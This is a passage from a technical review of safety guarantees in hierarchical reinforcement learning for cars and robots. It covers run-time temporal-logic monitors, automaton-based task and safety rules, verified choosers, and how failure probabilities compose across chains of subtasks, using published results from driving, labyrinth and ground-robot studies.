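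No scenario involves a pedestrian, and the verified hazard test takes a list of vehicles as input. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) includes a readable rule that a car should put safety first when somebody is on the crosswalk, and tests it in CARLA with a pedestrian hidden from view. However, the rule is used in the reward, so it influences what the car learns but cannot stop the car from driving on.

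### WiseMove checks rules as the car drives

*WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) uses temporal logic at run time instead of proving anything in advance. Its simulated car has five learned subtasks: keep lane, stop, wait, follow and change lane. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) define when each may start. For example, "change lane" cannot start in the junction or the stop region. A subtask ends when it succeeds or runs out of time, or when the car collides with something or breaks a traffic rule.

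The monitor also helps with training, because the agent receives a large penalty for breaking a rule. Lee and colleagues trained each subtask for 100,000 steps with and without some additional formulas, such as one that forbids "follow" from getting too close to the vehicle ahead. With the formulas, the success rate of "wait" rose from zero to 94%, and that of "stop" from 46% to 94%.

Ending a subtask when a rule is broken, though, has the same drawback as starting recovery after a violation. The rule □(in junction → junction clear) becomes false only once the car is in the junction with another vehicle, and ending the subtask does not take the car back out. The experiments do not test what happens next, because breaking a rule ends the whole episode as a failure.

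Lee and colleagues deal with the delay by using Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many possible sequences of subtasks before each choice. The learned high-level policy guides the search. The monitor checks the simulated futures, and the car starts the subtask with the best results. The car can therefore reject a choice before breaking the rule on the road, provided that the simulation predicts the other vehicles correctly.

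They tested this at a junction with up to six other vehicles, where every vehicle has to stop before crossing and none may turn.

| Outcome | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.7% | 98.0% |
| Broke a traffic rule | 4.24% | 0.60% |
| Collided | 4.41% | 1.40% |

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the search. The first column averages ten separately trained high-level policies, while every run in the second column used a single policy that succeeded 92% of the time on its own, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is from 92% to 98%. With the search, the car still collided about 14 times in 1,000 episodes, even though the setting was simple and the search could use a good model of the traffic.

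### Separate automata for the task and for safety

HPRL's program is written for particular manoeuvres, and changing the task may mean changing the program and repeating the proof. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) made the task easier to change by separating it from the safety rules. One automaton records progress, such as "shopping done, child not yet collected", and another records what the agent must avoid, such as driving into a lake.

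The agent learns one subtask for each subgoal. A subtask may start anywhere and ends only when the agent reaches the subgoal. The high-level policy then calculates the best order of subtasks from the current state and the current position in the task automaton. For a new task with the same subgoals and safety rules, the high-level policy needs only 10 to 50 rounds of recalculation and no further practice in the environment.

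The handover is easy to check when each subgoal is a single state, as the theory assumes, because every subtask then has exactly one exit state. In their robot-arm tasks, where movement is continuous, Araki and colleagues had to use small regions as subgoals instead, so the arm can arrive at different positions and speeds.

The framework's main guarantee is that the agent finishes the task, under certain conditions on the rewards. It does not guarantee that the agent obeys the safety rules, because breaking one only adds a penalty. If the only way to finish is to break a rule, the best policy breaks it. Araki and colleagues note that a designer can reverse this priority by ending a training run whenever the agent breaks a rule, but the agent may then never finish the task.

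They also state that the safety rule cannot change when the agent reaches a subgoal. The agent learns each subtask separately, without knowing how much of the task it has completed. This limitation matters on the road. Suppose a subgoal is to pass the sign at the start of a school zone, where the speed limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h. The rule has to change just as the car reaches the subgoal.

If the car's state includes its position on a map, the designer can avoid this problem with one fixed rule, "never exceed 30 km/h inside the zone". But a rule based only on position does not work if the speed limit depends on what the agent has already done. For example, a minibus might drive along a street to the school, collect some children and return the same way. If its operator allows 50 km/h when it is empty and 30 km/h with children on board, it may drive at 45 km/h on the way there but not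 on the way back.

Even the fixed rule for the school zone leaves a handover problem. The subtask "drive to the sign" ends at the sign, so its training never covers the road beyond. The car may reach the sign at 50 km/h, which is legal up to that point, and start the next subtask 20 km/h over the limit. With the brakes from the crossing example, it must start braking about 19 metres before the sign to meet the new limit in time.

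Araki and colleagues describe a workaround in which the agent learns a version of each subtask for every state of the safety automaton, and the high-level policy passes the current safety state to the next subtask. The minibus would then have separate versions of each subtask for driving empty and driving with children, but would need more training.

### Safety rules that change with the task

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) removed the limit by giving each stage of the task its own safety rule. The agent learns a single policy that takes the current subgoals and stage as inputs. A safety critic estimates the smallest safety margin the agent will have at any future step, and the agent picks the most rewarding action for which this estimate is positive.

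A newer method was compared with the Logical Options Framework on a simulated point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. In one task, the agent had to avoid a region until it reached the first subgoal, after which the region became safe. The newer method succeeded in 60%, 97.5% and 87.5% of runs, and the Logical Options Framework never succeeded.

That result is weaker evidence about changing rules than it looks, because the older method succeeded in only 0%, 15% and 9% of runs even when the forbidden region never changed. Its main problem in these tests was probably that it relies on penalties to enforce any safety rule, fixed or changing. Success also depended heavily on how the critic measured safety. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the smallest future margin with a limit on total expected cost, average success on the safety tasks fell from 75% to 5%.

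The newer method still has a readable automaton, but it lacks the older systems' separate manoeuvres, which a designer can test and reuse. Its proof applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions, and covers only the agent's behaviour after learning has converged.

### Newer tools for checking the chooser

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest recent counterpart to HPRL's proof, a tool that checks behaviour trees, which many robots use as their high-level policy. The robot runs through the tree from the top at every "tick". At some branches it tries behaviours in turn until one works, and at others it carries them out in turn until one fails. The tool translates the tree and a model of the robot's surroundings for a model checker, which either confirms that an LTL rule holds or returns a run that breaks it.

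Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a drone controller from earlier research and found a previously unreported run in which it failed to prioritise its battery as intended. Their tool can also include neural networks at the ends of the branches, so users need not assume how every learned part behaves. The tool assumes that every behaviour reports back immediately and that the surroundings stay still during a tick, although a car at 20 m/s would move 2 metres during a 0.1-second tick.

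A robot can also run the check on board, but the check has to be fast. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, describe an earlier system for overtaking in a simulator. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages added about 3 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 30 metres. They therefore wrote a small model checker that runs inside the robot's code and plans several moves ahead. It assumes that obstacles do not move, so it suits a cleaning robot better than a car in traffic.

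### Checking a learned chooser

Newer driving systems often reverse the original arrangement by putting a learned policy at the top. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, for example, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) train a high-level policy to choose manoeuvre templates, which ordinary control software evaluates and carries out. Nobody can verify such a policy by reading it, so the system has to check each of the policy's choices.

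*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks the choices of a language model, which ranks three pairs of actions such as "slow down" and "stay in lane". The system translates each pair into a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula and can add German traffic rules. It then computes which states the car could reach while obeying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. It accepts the highest-ranked pair that leaves at least one reachable state at every time step. If it accepts none, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.

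The result depends on how the system predicts other traffic. Lin and colleagues compared a version that assumes each vehicle will make its most likely movement with one that allows for every movement within set limits. They ran each version 30 times in each of three motorway settings.

| Prediction of other vehicles | Traffic rules included | Runs without a collision | Time in fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
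| Most likely movement | No | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7% |
| Most likely movement | Yes | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25–26% |
| All allowed movements | No | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% |
| All allowed movements | Yes | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26–27% |

An earlier language-model driver without this check avoided collisions in 93%, 53% and 77% of runs. The improvement is large, but each version drove for only nine minutes in total, across 90 runs of six seconds each.

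Checking a single choice also does not prove that the choice is safe. Lin and colleagues compute an over-approximation of the reachable states, which can prove that a car cannot reach a bad state. Here the check must show that the car can reach a good state, but the computed set may include states that the car cannot reach. The guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe manoeuvre, which the system prepares in parallel.

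Adding traffic rules made the car use that manoeuvre much more often, partly because many runs began too close to the vehicle ahead. The rules can also conflict. In one city scene, the car was going so fast that it could keep a legal distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without a reason.

Someone has to write the rules in these systems. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts rules about red lights, speed and distance from recordings of human driving. Used as a shield for a learned driver on a simulated benchmark, these rules cut collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7. If an action would break the rules and another road user is close, the shield substitutes the action with the largest predicted safety margin. The substitute may still break a rule if every alternative does.

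The recordings contain only acceptable driving, so Nukapotula and colleagues had to create bad examples by altering them, for instance by adding tailgating. When they used the same method on recordings of a pavement robot, the resulting rules caught 46% of the hardest type of violation to detect, while rules extracted without the altered examples caught none. A car can therefore satisfy every extracted rule and still drive in a way that a human driver would consider dangerous.

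When a learned manoeuvre does not behave as the upper level's model predicts, the agent can at least correct the model. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monitor tracks each learned subtask and sends the results to a symbolic planner, which updates its model and replans. This works well for a robot that finds a door locked, but it is too late for a car to correct its model after a collision shows that its "stop" manoeuvre needs more room.

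## How failure probabilities add up across a chain of subtasks

Learned manoeuvres rarely work every time, and the strict handover condition rules out a subtask that ends badly even once in a thousand runs. A designer who applies this condition to neural networks may have few subtasks left. The alternative is to accept a small probability δ that the whole task fails, then work out how much of δ to allocate to each subtask.

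### The product rule

Suppose the agent runs n subtasks in a fixed order. A subtask succeeds if it avoids the unsafe set and ends in the next subtask's entry set (another name for its initiation set). The last subtask only has to reach the goal safely. Let pᵢ be a success probability that subtask i reaches or exceeds from every state in its entry set. Then

Pr(all n subtasks succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

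The first subtask succeeds with probability at least p₁. If it does, the agent is somewhere in the second subtask's entry set. From any state in that set, the second subtask succeeds with probability at least p₂, so both succeed with probability at least p₁p₂. The same argument applies to the remaining subtasks.

| Subtasks in the chain | Success of the whole if each succeeds 99% of the time | Success each needs for 95% overall |
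|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.98% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.49% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.95% |

When failures are rare, adding their probabilities gives nearly the same answer as the product rule. If ten subtasks each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10% by addition and 9.6% by the product rule.

The rule suits tasks that end, because an agent that never stops will eventually fail if every subtask has some fixed minimum chance of failing. A car that starts a new subtask every 10 seconds runs 360 of them in an hour. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the rule guarantees only a 70% chance of an hour without a failure. To raise that to 95%, each subtask can fail at most about once in 7,000 runs.

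The bound holds even if failures are not independent, because pᵢ applies from every entry state, so nothing that happened earlier can push the success rate below it. An average over entry states does not guarantee this. For the car that changes lane and then follows a lorry, suppose "follow" always succeeds when the gap is long enough and always fails when it is too short. If 1% of its test runs start with a short gap, its average success rate is 99%. But if "change lane" always ends 15 metres behind the lorry, and that gap is too short, the chain fails every time.

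The state also has to include whatever affects success. A braking subtask may succeed on 99% of days because 1% are icy. If the state leaves out the ice, 99% looks like a fixed success rate for the subtask, but on an icy day the car may fail at every junction.

Failures here include lane changes that end safely but outside every entry set. One minus the product of the subtasks' success probabilities is therefore an upper limit on the probability that the agent enters the unsafe set before it completes the task.

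### A model with a failure state

Neary and colleagues built a design method on this calculation in 2021. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), Neary, Samyal and colleagues extended it to agents that cannot observe their full state. Each subtask c has an entry set, an exit set, a time limit and a learned policy. The exit set contains only the states that count as success, not every state in which the subtask might stop. From every state in its entry set, the subtask must reach its exit set within the time limit with probability at least p_c.

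Their composability rule requires each exit set to lie wholly inside or wholly outside every entry set. The high-level policy can then determine which subtasks may start next without knowing exactly where the last one ended. Suppose "change lane" counts any gap over 10 metres as a success, but "follow" may start only when the gap is at least 21 metres. The exit set then lies only partly inside the entry set, which breaks the rule. The designer can fix this by shrinking the exit set to gaps of at least 21 metres. Shorter gaps then count as failures of the lane change and lower p_c, so the subtask's failure rate includes bad handovers.

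The high-level model is a parametric MDP, meaning that its transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. Each of its states groups all the real states in which the same subtasks may start. It also has a goal state, and a failure state that covers everywhere else. Choosing subtask c leads with probability p_c to the one high-level state that contains c's exit set, and with probability 1 − p_c to the failure state, which the agent never leaves.

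Neary and colleagues prove that if every subtask meets its requirement, then under any high-level policy the real agent is at least as likely to reach the goal as the model predicts. This extends the product rule to policies that branch, choose at random or repeat subtasks. The proof lists every path to the goal in the model and shows, by induction along each path, that the real runs that follow it are at least as likely as the path. No real run follows two paths, so the probabilities can be added.

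The same model can turn a target for the whole task into targets for the subtasks. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the agent starts subtask c in high-level state s. The method minimizes the sum of all the p_c, subject to two constraints:

- For each state s other than the goal and failure states, Σ x(s, c) = 1[s is the start] + Σ x(s′, c′) p_c′, where the second sum covers the subtasks that lead to s. The agent therefore leaves each state as often as it enters it.
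- The corresponding sum for the goal state is at least 1 − δ.

The problem is bilinear because the unknowns x and p multiply each other. A commercial solver converts the problem into one with whole-number variables to find the best solution. The values of x also give the high-level policy, since they show how often the agent should choose each subtask in each state.

Training may fall short of these targets, so the method revises them as it goes:

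1. Solve the optimization problem for the current targets.
2. Train the subtask that is furthest below its target.
3. Estimate its success rate from test runs, and use the estimate as a lower limit on its target from then on.
4. If the subtask has used up its training budget, make the estimate an upper limit as well.
5. Stop if the model now predicts success often enough, or if no set of targets can work. Otherwise, start again.

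Step 4 matters most for safety. Without it, the plan could keep relying on a success rate that the subtask will never reach.

### The lava labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth of rooms with 12 subtasks, each crossing one room. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the task in failure. The agent had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. In the simplest version, the agent moves on a grid by turning or stepping forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action.

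At first the method trained only the four subtasks on the shortest route, which runs straight down through the lava rooms. Their target success rates were about 0.97 for two of them and 1.0 for the other two, which multiply to the route's target of 0.95. Subtask 4, which has to cross the upper lava room, was one of the two with a target of 0.97. After its full budget of 500,000 training steps, its success rate was 0.88, so the route could not have met its target even if the other three subtasks never failed.

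The method then switched to a longer route around the lava, with five subtasks and a target success rate of 0.99 for each. Once the subtasks met these targets, the predicted success rate for the whole route rose above 0.95. The whole process took under 2 million training steps, while a single policy for the entire labyrinth needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because their method is given the entry and exit sets and the single policy is not.

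They repeated the test in two harder versions. In one, the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings. Subtask 4 reached a success probability of 0.94 and the predicted success probability of the route was 0.91, so the method again routed the agent around the lava. This version assumes that something reliably stops a subtask when the agent reaches its exit set, which is hard to guarantee from images alone. In the other version, the agent rolled a ball through a physics simulation. To be in an entry or exit set, the ball had to be inside a circle with a radius of half a metre and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The method met its target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

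Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and solved them in turn. The method needed 150,000, 100,000 and 350,000 training steps for the first three. It needed none for the fourth, because earlier training already covered every room on the route. Before the agent took any steps in that labyrinth, the model predicted that the agent would meet the 0.95 target there, but the accuracy of such a prediction depends on the accuracy of the earlier estimates.

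### What test runs can establish

The theorem depends on each subtask's lowest success rate over all entry states. Neary and colleagues instead estimated the average rate, using 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. The average is never below the lowest rate, so using it can only make the agent look safer. On the grid, where each entry set is finite, a designer could test every entry state separately. The rolling-ball task has infinitely many entry states, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates there are rough.

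Estimating a subtask's success rate from a limited number of runs adds a second error. If a subtask succeeds in all 300 runs, its average success rate is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. If it fails three times, the observed rate is 0.99, but the lower bound at the same confidence is only about 0.974. Five subtasks that each succeed at a rate of 0.974 all succeed together 88% of the time, which is short of the 95% target. Neary and colleagues (2021) suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For 300 runs, its margin is about 7 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm a target of 0.99.

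The stopping rule makes this worse. The method estimates a subtask's success rate after each round of training and stops as soon as the predicted overall success rate passes 0.95, so a lucky set of test runs can end training early. Estimating the success rates again from fresh runs after training would remove this bias.

These problems seem to have been small in the labyrinths. When Neary and colleagues ran the complete agent during training, its success rate closely matched the predictions. This is good evidence for those labyrinths, but it does not provide the missing lower bounds.

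### From simulation to a ground robot

Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to drive a Warthog, a wheeled robot, around a building. They trained the subtasks in a fast simulation, tested them in a slower one that ran the robot's full software, and then used them on the real robot. Each subtask had to end within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of a target position and heading. The next subtask could start within 3 metres and 0.5 radians of the same target, so every successful ending lay inside the next subtask's entry set.

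The target was again 0.95. The first route used six subtasks, and 100 simulated runs of each gave these results:

| Subtask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Target | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The published targets multiply to only 0.90, so meeting them does not guarantee 0.95 for the route. With subtasks 1 and 5 at 0.98 and 0.97, subtask 4 has to be almost perfect. Further training raised its estimate to 1.00 and the product to 0.951, but 100 runs per subtask are too few to confirm a figure that high. Even if all six subtasks succeeded in every run, the results would support only about 0.97 for each, or 0.84 for the route.

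The real robot completed this route in all four runs plotted in the paper. Neary and colleagues then blocked the path with a barricade and added the barricade to the simulation. The success rate of subtask 2 fell to zero, and the method planned a route around the other side of the building, reusing two subtasks and training four new ones. The new route worked five times out of five in the detailed simulation but failed on the real robot, which never reached the heading required by subtask 8. The likely cause was loose gravel, which the simulation did not reproduce.

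To fix it, they changed the headings in subtask 8's entry and exit sets so that the robot could turn less sharply. That also changed where subtask 7 had to end and where subtask 9 had to start, so they retrained all three. The robot then completed the route consistently. Because the task was divided, they had to retrain only these three subtasks, but the problem had not shown up in subtask 8's success rate in simulation.

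### Why the previous subtask matters

Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a robot that drives between rooms and cannot reverse. Each doorway is a region where one subtask ends and the next begins. A robot that enters a doorway facing the next room can drive straight on, while one facing the other way has to make a much harder manoeuvre. A robot near the edge of the doorway is also more likely to hit the wall. The success rate of the next subtask therefore depends on the robot's position and heading within the doorway, as well as on which doorway it is in.

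Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the next subtask succeeds 99% of the time if the robot faces ahead and 60% if it does not. A robot arriving from the west room faces ahead 95% of the time, so its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. A robot arriving from the north room has to turn in the doorway and faces ahead only half the time, so its chance of success at the same subtask is about 80%.

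Splitting the doorway into two regions by heading would solve this example, but the approach doesn't work in general. Heading is continuous, and Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a separate region for every heading would require infinitely many regions.

### Planning for the worst entry state

For each region and subtask, Jothimurugan and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper limits on the probability of reaching a given next region. The lower limit is the probability from the worst starting state, and the upper limit is the probability from the best. Both are discounted, so a late arrival counts for less. They calculate limits on expected rewards in the same way. The high-level policy then chooses the subtask with the best value under the lower limits. In the doorway, it would use a probability of 60% whichever room the robot came from.

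Neary and colleagues take the same precaution with p_c. In this model, however, a subtask ends when the agent enters any other region, so an unplanned ending can lead to a new choice instead of counting as a failure.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also limit how much reward this caution can cost. Let ε_T be the largest gap between the lower and upper transition limits, ε_R the largest gap for rewards and N the number of regions. If Nε_T < 1 − γ, the cautious policy's expected return falls short of the best possible with the same subtasks by at most

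((1 − γ)ε_R + Nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − Nε_T)).

The condition is very demanding. In the nine-region example with γ = 0.99, ε_T has to be below about 0.0011. If a subtask takes 20 steps from one side of a doorway and 21 from the other, the discounted values differ by about 0.008, which exceeds that limit. Even at ε_T = 0.0001 with no variation in reward, the formula allows a loss of 9.9, although the return cannot exceed 1 in a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

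Jothimurugan and colleagues intend this version mainly as a guide to choosing regions. In practice, this means placing handovers in regions where all the states behave alike and that every route to the goal has to pass through. Their second algorithm drops the limits and alternates between planning and re-estimating each subtask's results from the states that the current plan produces. It performs well in their tests but has no guarantee.

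### Averages for each doorway

Planning for the worst state can rule out a good subtask even if that state almost never occurs. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, average over states instead. In one of their examples, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse among forklifts and workers. The designer supplies a map of the rooms, and the agent learns a policy for leaving each room by each door without hitting anything. The method uses a separate average for each door.

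Each door has an entrance distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state when the agent enters, including the positions of moving obstacles. The high-level policy must store which door the agent used, because the safe way out of a room can depend on the way in. Delgrange and colleagues prove that storing this is enough for the best plan in their model. The planning problem then has one state for each door and direction. For each door, a policy's success probability is its average over the entrance distribution. In the example above, the planner would use 97% for the west door and 80% for the north door.

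The model uses one distribution per door, on the assumption that this is enough. But a robot that enters the west room at an odd angle may also leave it at an odd angle, and the planner would not account for this.

Another problem is that the states in which the agent practises may differ from those in which it later arrives, because it learns each room separately, before any high-level policy exists. An earlier version of the work, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), limits the resulting error. The agent learns a small model of each room along with a policy for it, and a "transition loss" measures how often the model's next step differs from the real room's. If practice covers exactly the states in which the agent later arrives, the error for the whole map is at most a multiple of the average loss in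 the rooms, plus a term for errors in the learned entrance distributions.

That multiple can be very large because one of its factors is the largest ratio between how often an entry state occurs during practice and during use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, that factor is about 14,000.

The measured losses were also too high for the guarantee to be useful. In a grid world with moving adversaries, the four learned policies had losses between 0.48 and 0.78, where 0 is perfect. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, even the simplest bound for a single room allows an error of more than 40 in a value that lies between 0 and 1.

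The test runs give a better idea of how well the method works. The agent starts with a number of lives and loses one whenever it hits an adversary or runs out of time.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
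| 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The hierarchical agent used the same four policies, one for each direction, in every room. A standard single-level agent could not learn the task. Every predicted value in the table is too high, four of the five by a factor of more than 20, although the paper describes them as close to the measured values. Part of the gap may come from slow journeys, because the discounted value combines success with speed, but overestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety estimate.

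### Carrying the distribution forward

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* also divides a racetrack into segments, but it tracks the probability that the agent is in each state after every segment instead of using the single worst state or a fixed average. Each segment has a table A of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a list b of the probabilities of an error from each state. If x lists the state probabilities at the start of a segment, the probability of an error in that segment is x · b, and xA lists the probabilities of finishing it safely in each state.

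For two segments in a known order, the total error probability is x · b₁ + xA₁ · b₂, and longer sequences follow the same pattern. This calculation is exact for the model. The set of all starting distributions for which the total stays below a chosen limit is a probabilistic counterpart of the safe starting set.

If the order is unknown, the paper uses an extension of Hoare's rule of composition. The assertion {φ} C {ψ} {ε} means that if the starting distribution satisfies φ, then segment C causes an error with probability at most ε, and the distribution over the runs without an error satisfies ψ. Suppose that {φ} C {ψ} {ε} and {φ′} C′ {ψ′} {ε′} both hold, and that ψ implies φ′. Then running C followed by C′ causes an error with probability at most

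1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

This is the product rule again, but the conditions apply to a distribution over states instead of to every state. If several segments preserve the same φ with error at most ε, then running any k of them in any order causes an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The shared φ plays the role of W in the theorem for safety with certainty.

The paper's example has two states. From state 1, the agent has an error 20% of the time, stays in state 1 60% of the time and moves to state 2 20% of the time. From state 2, it has an error 10% of the time, moves to state 1 20% of the time and stays in state 2 70% of the time. Let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start has a 70% chance of state 1, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, above the paper's stated limit of 0.15. The runs without an error still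 satisfy φ, so the rule applies again.

For two rounds from that start, the three approaches give different answers:

- The exact calculation gives 30.1%.
- The rule with φ gives 1 − 0.83², or 31.1%.
- Assuming the worst state each time gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

### A racing car with imperfect perception

The driving study uses the simulated grid car described earlier, which never fails if it starts straight and its perception is perfect. The study therefore mainly measures the effect of perception errors. A neural network estimates the car's position from 21 LiDAR beams. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or runs out of time in a segment.

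The table gives the highest error probability over four segments for three kinds of start. In each case the description holds with a probability of at least 0.9, and the car always starts within 45 degrees of straight ahead.

| Segments | Centred and straight | Near the centre | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 58.6% | 80.4% |
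| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 52.2% | 51.3% |

When the car starts centred, a right turn and two straights followed by a left turn lead to more errors than four left turns in a row. The fourth row shows that the right turn and two straights cause an error in at most 6% of runs, so the final left turn must fail in at least 48% of the runs that reach it. In the sequence of four left turns, the failure rate averages about 10% per turn. Both sequences use the same left-turn controller and perception, so the difference must come from where the earlier segments leave the car. No single success rate for "turn left" would predict both results.

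The rule for unknown orders gives much weaker limits on the probability of failure here. For any mixture of the three segments, the smallest ε the search found was 0.74, so the limit for four segments is over 99%. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the limit for four segments is 43%. For straights alone, both are zero, however many straights there are. Based on these figures, a designer could keep the car off tracks with left turns until its perception improves.

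The calculation is fast because it relies on measured error rates instead of analysing the neural network itself. Preparing the tables took six minutes for the car, compared with weeks for the earlier track-segment proof, and computing the results for whole sequences then took a fraction of a second. To measure the error rates, the method runs the network on recorded readings, counts how often each true state produces each estimate, and treats these frequencies as exact probabilities. The paper says its error probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because they come from simplified models.

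Its second study shows how much the choice of recordings matters. TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system, uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. It classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet most often classifies the aircraft as pointing to one side.

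For an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability of at least 0.9, the highest probability of straying too far over two periods of 20 steps is:

| Light | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

A designer who pooled the images would expect a failure probability of about 31% in all conditions, which is ten times too high in good light and far too low in the dark. The order of lighting conditions also matters, because an aircraft that begins in the dark may still be off course when the light improves, and so start the bright period in a worse state.

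Both studies assume that the network's error at each step depends only on the current state and conditions. If a wrong estimate has a 10% chance at each step, independent of earlier steps, five in a row happen once in 100,000 attempts. But low sun on a camera lens can cause the same wrong estimate at every step until the vehicle turns. Five in a row could then be almost as likely as one, and the vehicle would steer the wrong way each time.

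## Learning from experience which subtasks and subgoals are safe

The methods in the previous section plan with success rates or error tables measured beforehand. An agent can instead learn how safe its subtasks are while it learns its task. It usually does this with a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that a choice will turn out safe. A critic doesn't need a model of how the world responds to each action, but it does need experience, including some of things going wrong.

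*Learning to be Safe* (2020) first trains a critic to estimate the probability that a single action in a given state will eventually lead to a failure. The agent then learns new tasks using only actions for which this probability is low. This agent failed substantially less often during learning than agents trained with earlier methods. Ascari and colleagues object that the method treats every unsafe event as the end of the episode, whereas a car that bumps into another may well drive on. Their own method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, scores whole subtasks.

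### A safety score for a whole subtask

The method starts from p(s, a), the probability that the single action a is safe in state s. A small logic program computes it from the designer's rules and the agent's sensor readings. One rule, for example, makes an action unsafe if it moves the agent into a cell where a pedestrian is standing. The score of subtask o from state s is the expected product of these probabilities over the T steps of its run:

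q(s, o) = E[ p(s₀, a₀) × p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ].

Multiplying each step's probability of being safe assumes that the steps are independent once the states and actions are known. If the agent spends three steps passing one object that has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, multiplying counts the same uncertainty three times and gives a 73% chance of safety instead of 90%, which errs on the side of caution.

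The agent cannot work out the expectation directly, because it does not know where its actions will lead. But the score also satisfies the step-by-step equation from the earlier discussion of termination:

q(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · q(s′, o) ) ].

The termination probability β determines how much weight the future gets. If the subtask stops in s′ with probability 0.25 and the rest of the run would score 0.8, the bracketed term is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

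If a subtask never stops, the equation may not determine a unique score. For example, a parked car that waits forever has p = 1 and β = 0 and stays in the same state, so the equation reduces to q = q, which any number satisfies. Ascari and colleagues limit each subtask to N steps, which rules this case out.

Their proof takes two guesses at the scores and repeatedly puts both through the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, the guesses differ by at most their original difference times the probability that the subtask is still running after k steps. That probability is zero after N rounds, so every starting guess leads to the same scores, which are the equation's only solution.

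The same inequality also helps with subtasks that the assumption excludes. If a subtask has a 10% chance of ending at each step, it has no maximum length, but after 44 rounds less than 1% of the original difference remains. A time limit satisfies the assumption only if the state includes the elapsed time, because β depends on the state alone.

To learn the scores, the agent keeps an estimate q̂ for each state and subtask. After each step, it computes a target from the equation and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

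y = p(s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · q̂(s′, o) ),

q̂(s, o) ← q̂(s, o) + α · ( y − q̂(s, o) ).

Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the action is 90% safe, the subtask continues and the estimate for the next state is 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.522. The target always lies between 0 and 1, so the estimates do too. A table can hold the estimates for a small map, but a large or continuous state space needs a neural network.

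The score does not depend on which subtask the high-level policy chooses next, so the critic can learn from runs under any high-level policy, either before the agent starts on its task (pretraining) or alongside it (online).

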